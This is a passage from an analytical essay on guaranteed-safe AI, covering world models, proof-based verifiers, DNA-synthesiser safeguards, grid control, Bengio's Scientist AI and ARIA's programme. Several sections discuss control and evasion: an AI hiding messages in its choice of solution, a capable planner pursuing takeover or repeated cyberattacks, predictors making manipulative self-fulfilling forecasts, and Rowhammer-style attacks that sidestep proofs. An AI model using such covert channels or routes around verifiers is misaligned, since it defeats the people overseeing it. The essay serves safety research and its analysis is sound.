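never changes, so the weight can never move further from the centre than $\sqrt{2E/k}$. If $k = 2$ and the starting energy is at most 1, the distance never exceeds 1. An engineer can prove this for all time without knowing where the weight started or how fast it was moving. The Lyapunov proof for the battery controller works in much the same way. Omohundro's critics doubt that anyone will find such a convenient quantity for a brain or a large neural network. He concedes that nobody can predict an intelligent system's behaviour in detail, but he thinks engineers can still constrain it.

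Fourth, Dickson argues that AI will help too late. He expected it to speed up proofs but not modelling, where experts had already spent millions of hours, and thought only a superintelligence would make a big difference. AI has since advanced faster than even the approach's supporters had planned for. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had beaten his expectations. Ammann's plan of May 2026 cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

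Dickson's distinction between proving and modelling still matters. A proof checker can immediately and reliably check each proof an AI system attempts, so the system can try millions of times. Testing a model of the immune system requires experiments, which AI may speed up, but not to the pace of a proof checker.

The last premise is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The wiring may differ from the design, or somebody may have added a back door, so Dickson expects any guarantee to require continual physical inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but her plan still lists this as an open problem. Utilities have a simpler version of the problem. Florida Power & Light had to send people to inspect its equipment to discover that its ratings didn't match.

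### Three claims about a DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesisers, which anyone can buy for a few thousand dollars, became the test case in this dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier near-term goals a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

Dickson understood the goal as a machine that could judge whether any given genetic sequence might harm people. The sequence could encode a new virus, or someone could insert it into a human cell with a gene-editing tool. He argued that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects would be to simulate it in a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating it for a year would cover nearly $10^{18}$ times as much cell time, and human cells are more complex than the one simulated.

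Omohundro said he had never proposed this. In his scheme, a biosafety board decides which sequences are acceptable and signs them cryptographically, and the machine makes nothing without a valid signature. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases its keys. The proof then concerns electronics, software and cryptography, which engineers know how to model.

Ammann defended a more ambitious claim. She argued that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This doesn't require predicting how ill the virus would make people. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surface, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work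 but far less than simulating a body.

| Claim | What someone has to model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a harmful sequence (Dickson's reading) | Human bodies, and what people might do with the DNA | Very little, but nobody can build the model |
| The machine makes only approved sequences (Omohundro) | The machine, and ways of tampering with it | The board approves something dangerous, or an attacker uses another machine |
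| The virus can't enter human cells (Ammann) | Contact between pairs of proteins | The DNA encodes a toxin or a crop disease, or a predicted contact is wrong |

Omohundro's version relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe. If its members sign a dangerous sequence by mistake, the proof remains valid and the machine makes the sequence. An approved list also delays harmless research on new sequences until the board has reviewed them. A list of banned pathogens would cause less delay, but it wouldn't stop the machine from making a virus nobody had seen before.

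Ammann's check is conservative, since it would also forbid some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. But it is sound only if the predictions about proteins never miss a real contact. It could also fail to catch a virus that enters cells only when two of its proteins act together. Ammann adds further steps, including stocking antibodies against each threatening protein and refusing to synthesise any fragment for which no antibody is possible. She says all this is beyond current capabilities.

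Dickson and Omohundro disagree less than they seem to. Dickson is right that nobody can prove a synthesiser harmless, and Omohundro is probably right that engineers could build one that obeys a list. Grid engineers narrow their claims in the same way when they certify voltages and leave line temperatures to another check. Showing that a synthesiser obeys a list is useful as long as nobody presents it as proof that the synthesiser is harmless.

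Supporters also pointed out that a guarantee can put a bound on a probability rather than promise perfect safety. Dickson replied that a machine with even a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest. For threats this severe, the bound would have to be so low that a small error in the world model could exceed it.

### People in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. Their nondeterministic models therefore only list what a person might do.

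This works best when physics limits the list. Suppose a pedestrian can run at most 5 metres a second and a car can brake at 5 metres a second squared. A car travelling at $v$ metres a second takes $v/5$ seconds to stop, and a pedestrian standing $d$ metres from its path takes at least $d/5$ seconds to reach it. If $v$ is no greater than $d$, the car can always stop in time, so the verifier doesn't need a model of how the pedestrian decides where to go.

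But this rule would make the car useless in a city. With people on the pavement 2 metres away, it could travel at only 2 metres a second, or about 7 kilometres an hour. Drivers go faster because they trust people not to leap into the road. To allow a normal speed, the modeller has to remove that leap from the list. The proof then depends on an assumption about psychology that will occasionally be false.

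The effects of an AI system that talks to people are harder to bound, because it acts on them through what they believe. A maximum running speed limits where a person can move, but persuasion has no comparable limit. If the world model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, the verifier can't approve any message. If it rules out some responses, such as handing over a password, someone has to justify that for every reader and every message a very capable system might write.

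Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A sceptical researcher asked her to sketch a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that would forbid exploiting it. Her proposal mostly avoids the need for either by keeping the AI system away from people. The system receives a formal problem and returns a solution with a proof, and a checker determines whether the solution can be released.

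Even a correct solution could carry a hidden message if the system could choose among several. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

But few practical problems have a single answer. If 1,000 batteries can each start charging at either of two equally good times, the choice of schedule can carry 1,000 bits, enough for a text of 125 characters. Ammann would allow a looser rule that caps how much information the choice can carry. The researcher also asked how much economically valuable work AI systems could do if they were limited to tasks with formally checked, unique answers. Grid scheduling might qualify under the looser rule, but teaching, negotiating and medical advice would not.

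Some of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples go well beyond such tasks. For an AI system that diagnoses disease, their proposed world model includes the complexities of human physiology and pathology. For a household robot, it covers different home layouts and tasks, and the specification requires that no human is harmed. They acknowledge that their more ambitious examples don't exist yet.

### The argument from capable planners

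Dalrymple and colleagues have an interesting reply to anyone who thinks the world is too complex to model even in principle. In outline:

1. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably.
2. It could do this only if it could predict the world accurately enough.
3. So if AI can become dangerous in this way, accurate enough world models are possible.

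This argument answers well the objection that the world is too chaotic for any useful model, since anyone who believes that should also doubt that an AI system could carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world. But it shows only that a model good enough for the planner can exist, and a verifier needs a different kind of model.

The solar feeder shows why. Suppose an attacker wants to push the voltage above 1.05 pu and knows only that the line's resistance is at least 0.03. By the formula $V^2 = 1 + 2rP$, any export above 0.1025 / 0.06, or about 1.71, is enough, however high the resistance is. An engineer who wants to keep the voltage below 1.05 pu needs an upper bound on the resistance, because without one, no export can be shown to be safe. The attacker can therefore be sure the plan will work using a model that can't support a safety guarantee.

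A planner can also choose plans that avoid whatever it can't predict, while a verifier has to handle every action the controller might propose. A planner can also learn from failure and try again. Even if each attempt succeeds only 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. Retrying helps less when a failed attempt would alert the defenders, as it might in an attempt to seize control of a country. It helps a lot with cyberattacks, which people can often repeat.

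Developers also have to obtain the model. A capable planner's knowledge of the world may be spread across billions of neural-network weights that nobody can read, inside the system that people don't trust. Developers would have to extract the model and check it before they let the planner act. A less capable, more trusted system might help to build a model, but the argument from planners gives no assurance that this model would be good enough.

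Finally, AI can do harm without any elaborate plan. A chatbot doesn't need an accurate model of the patient's body to give wrong advice about a medicine, but proving that its advice is safe would require one.

### When the AI changes what the model describes

A world model can be accurate when engineers test it and become inaccurate because the controller changes the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues write that powerful AI will probably itself create new situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift.

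This can happen even at the edge of a grid, where people decide when to use power. Suppose 1,000 households each have an electric car with a 7-kilowatt charger, and in any hour of the night each has an independent 10% chance of charging. On average, 100 cars charge at once and draw 700 kilowatts. The standard deviation is about 9.5 cars, so the load will almost always stay below 900 kilowatts. An engineer could use that figure in a model without knowing anything about individual drivers. Ammann says the approach can handle people when the law of large numbers smooths out their actions, as it does here.

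Now a learned controller learns that electricity is cheap at two in the morning and offers a discount for charging then. If 600 households respond, the load is 4,200 kilowatts, more than four times the bound. The old figure was correct, but it depended on people acting independently, and the discount gave them all the same reason to charge at the same time. An engineer can model how drivers respond to prices, but has to measure that response first, and it will change again when drivers install apps that look for discounts.

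A more capable system has more ways to leave the conditions in which people tested the model. Omohundro's example of an attack from outside a model is Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly reads certain memory cells until nearby bits flip. Proofs about a chip's digital logic assume that memory keeps its contents, so the attack gets around them without breaking any rule in the model.

For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the specification also forbids the system from entering conditions where the theory might be inaccurate. On the solar feeder, this could mean never exporting more power than engineers have tested. Such a boundary is harder to draw for a market or a social network, where an unprecedented situation may look ordinary until people react to it.

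*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why accurate prediction doesn't solve this. A model can learn from driving records that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To certify a self-driving car, an engineer also needs to know what happens when visibility falls while the car is moving, and whether the car can still operate safely. That requires a causal model, because it is a question about the effect of a change. Similarly, years of charging data predict the households' load very well, but only until someone changes the price.

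### Bengio's predictor and other learned guardrails

If people can't write a world model by hand, they may have to train one. Machine-learning methods are prone to confident errors in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues discuss models that keep many theories and weigh each by how well it fits the data. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, takes this approach.

Suppose the data leave three theories with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. They put the chance that a certain action does serious harm at 0, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. The overall probability of harm is

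$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.005.$$

A guardrail that allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would block the action, even though the action is perfectly safe under the most likely theory and almost all the caution comes from the least likely one. With enough computing power, the estimated weights should approach the correct ones for the theories under consideration. But if none of those theories includes the mechanism that does the harm, more computing power won't reveal it. The 1996 model of the western American power grid had this problem.

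Bengio has developed these ideas into a design called Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its core as a Predictor that estimates the probability of events but has no goals of its own. Before another AI system takes a consequential action, such as installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty.

A predictor can also affect what it predicts. If depositors read a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts come true might learn to issue self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio proposes consequence-invariant training, which does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its own statements. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but depositors may still react to the forecast.

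LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, has backed the design with a formal safety case, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). The theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues separately for the Predictor's accuracy and for safety, and derives a safety bound. The argument for accuracy depends on assumptions about what statements mean, how well engineers train the system and how it generalises. It is not a proof that the model's list of outcomes includes everything that can happen. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with partly independent controls.

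Experiments with simpler guardrails give mixed results. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that operate a computer. A language model acts as the world model and predicts the short-term and long-term risks of each action. With large commercial models in this role, the agents followed safety policies more often and completed more tasks safely. A much smaller model improved significantly after training on a larger one's predictions. An analysis of failures showed that the guardrail was limited by the model's reasoning and by the safety policy people had given it.

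*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026) compares several ways of using a world model's forecasts, which differ in how much the forecasts influence an agent's decisions. Safety did not improve steadily as that influence increased. Letting forecasts constrain the agent could provide useful protection, but the benefit depended on the model and the environment. Constraining the agent this way also required much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

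The same study tests the forecasts separately by comparing them with recorded sequences of actions. This is better than a matched-model test, which judges a guardrail by its own model. But records made under one agent may contain few of the situations another agent would create, so a good score on them doesn't bound the error.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme was originally meant to test guarantees on physical systems. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes the aim as a general method for building specialised AI agents that have quantitative guarantees and perform better and more robustly than existing operations. ARIA invited proposals in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

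The programme later cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through narrow, guaranteed applications and avoid the risks of a general chat service. That plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The cancellation means that the programme's main idea has had little testing on physical systems, but none of these reasons implies that researchers tried to model a grid and failed.

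Its grid project, SAGEflex, set out to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, it was due to run from February 2025 to May 2026. *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results. One is a training method for coordinating many devices while accounting for network constraints and uncertainty. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by using reinforcement learning to adjust their processors' power limits. These are useful steps towards learned grid control, but neither description mentions a safety certificate. The project's third objective was to connect its software to ARIA's gatekeeper.

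Another project shows how much work comes before any proof. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of the processes those professionals described. Supply chains are one of Ammann's favourable cases, but the team still had to learn most of the system's rules by asking people.

Ammann's team accepts proposals for critical software with machine-checked proofs as part of the cybersecurity work that now comes first. Applicants must state their assumptions and the attacks they have considered. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks each verified system. This is a sensible way to look for errors in the assumptions, because the attackers don't have to accept the defenders' model. In early December 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call.

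Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Some control signals for power grids and water systems that used to travel on dedicated wires now go over the internet, and the firewall would protect those connections. It could make a grid safer without a model of the grid, because the proof would cover only the software that handles the messages. The firewall could still let through a valid message containing a harmful command.

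Ammann's plan lists possible applications beyond energy grids, including climate, epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. Ammann suggests that verification in these areas may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, much as Brian Cantwell Smith recommended for computer programs in 1985.
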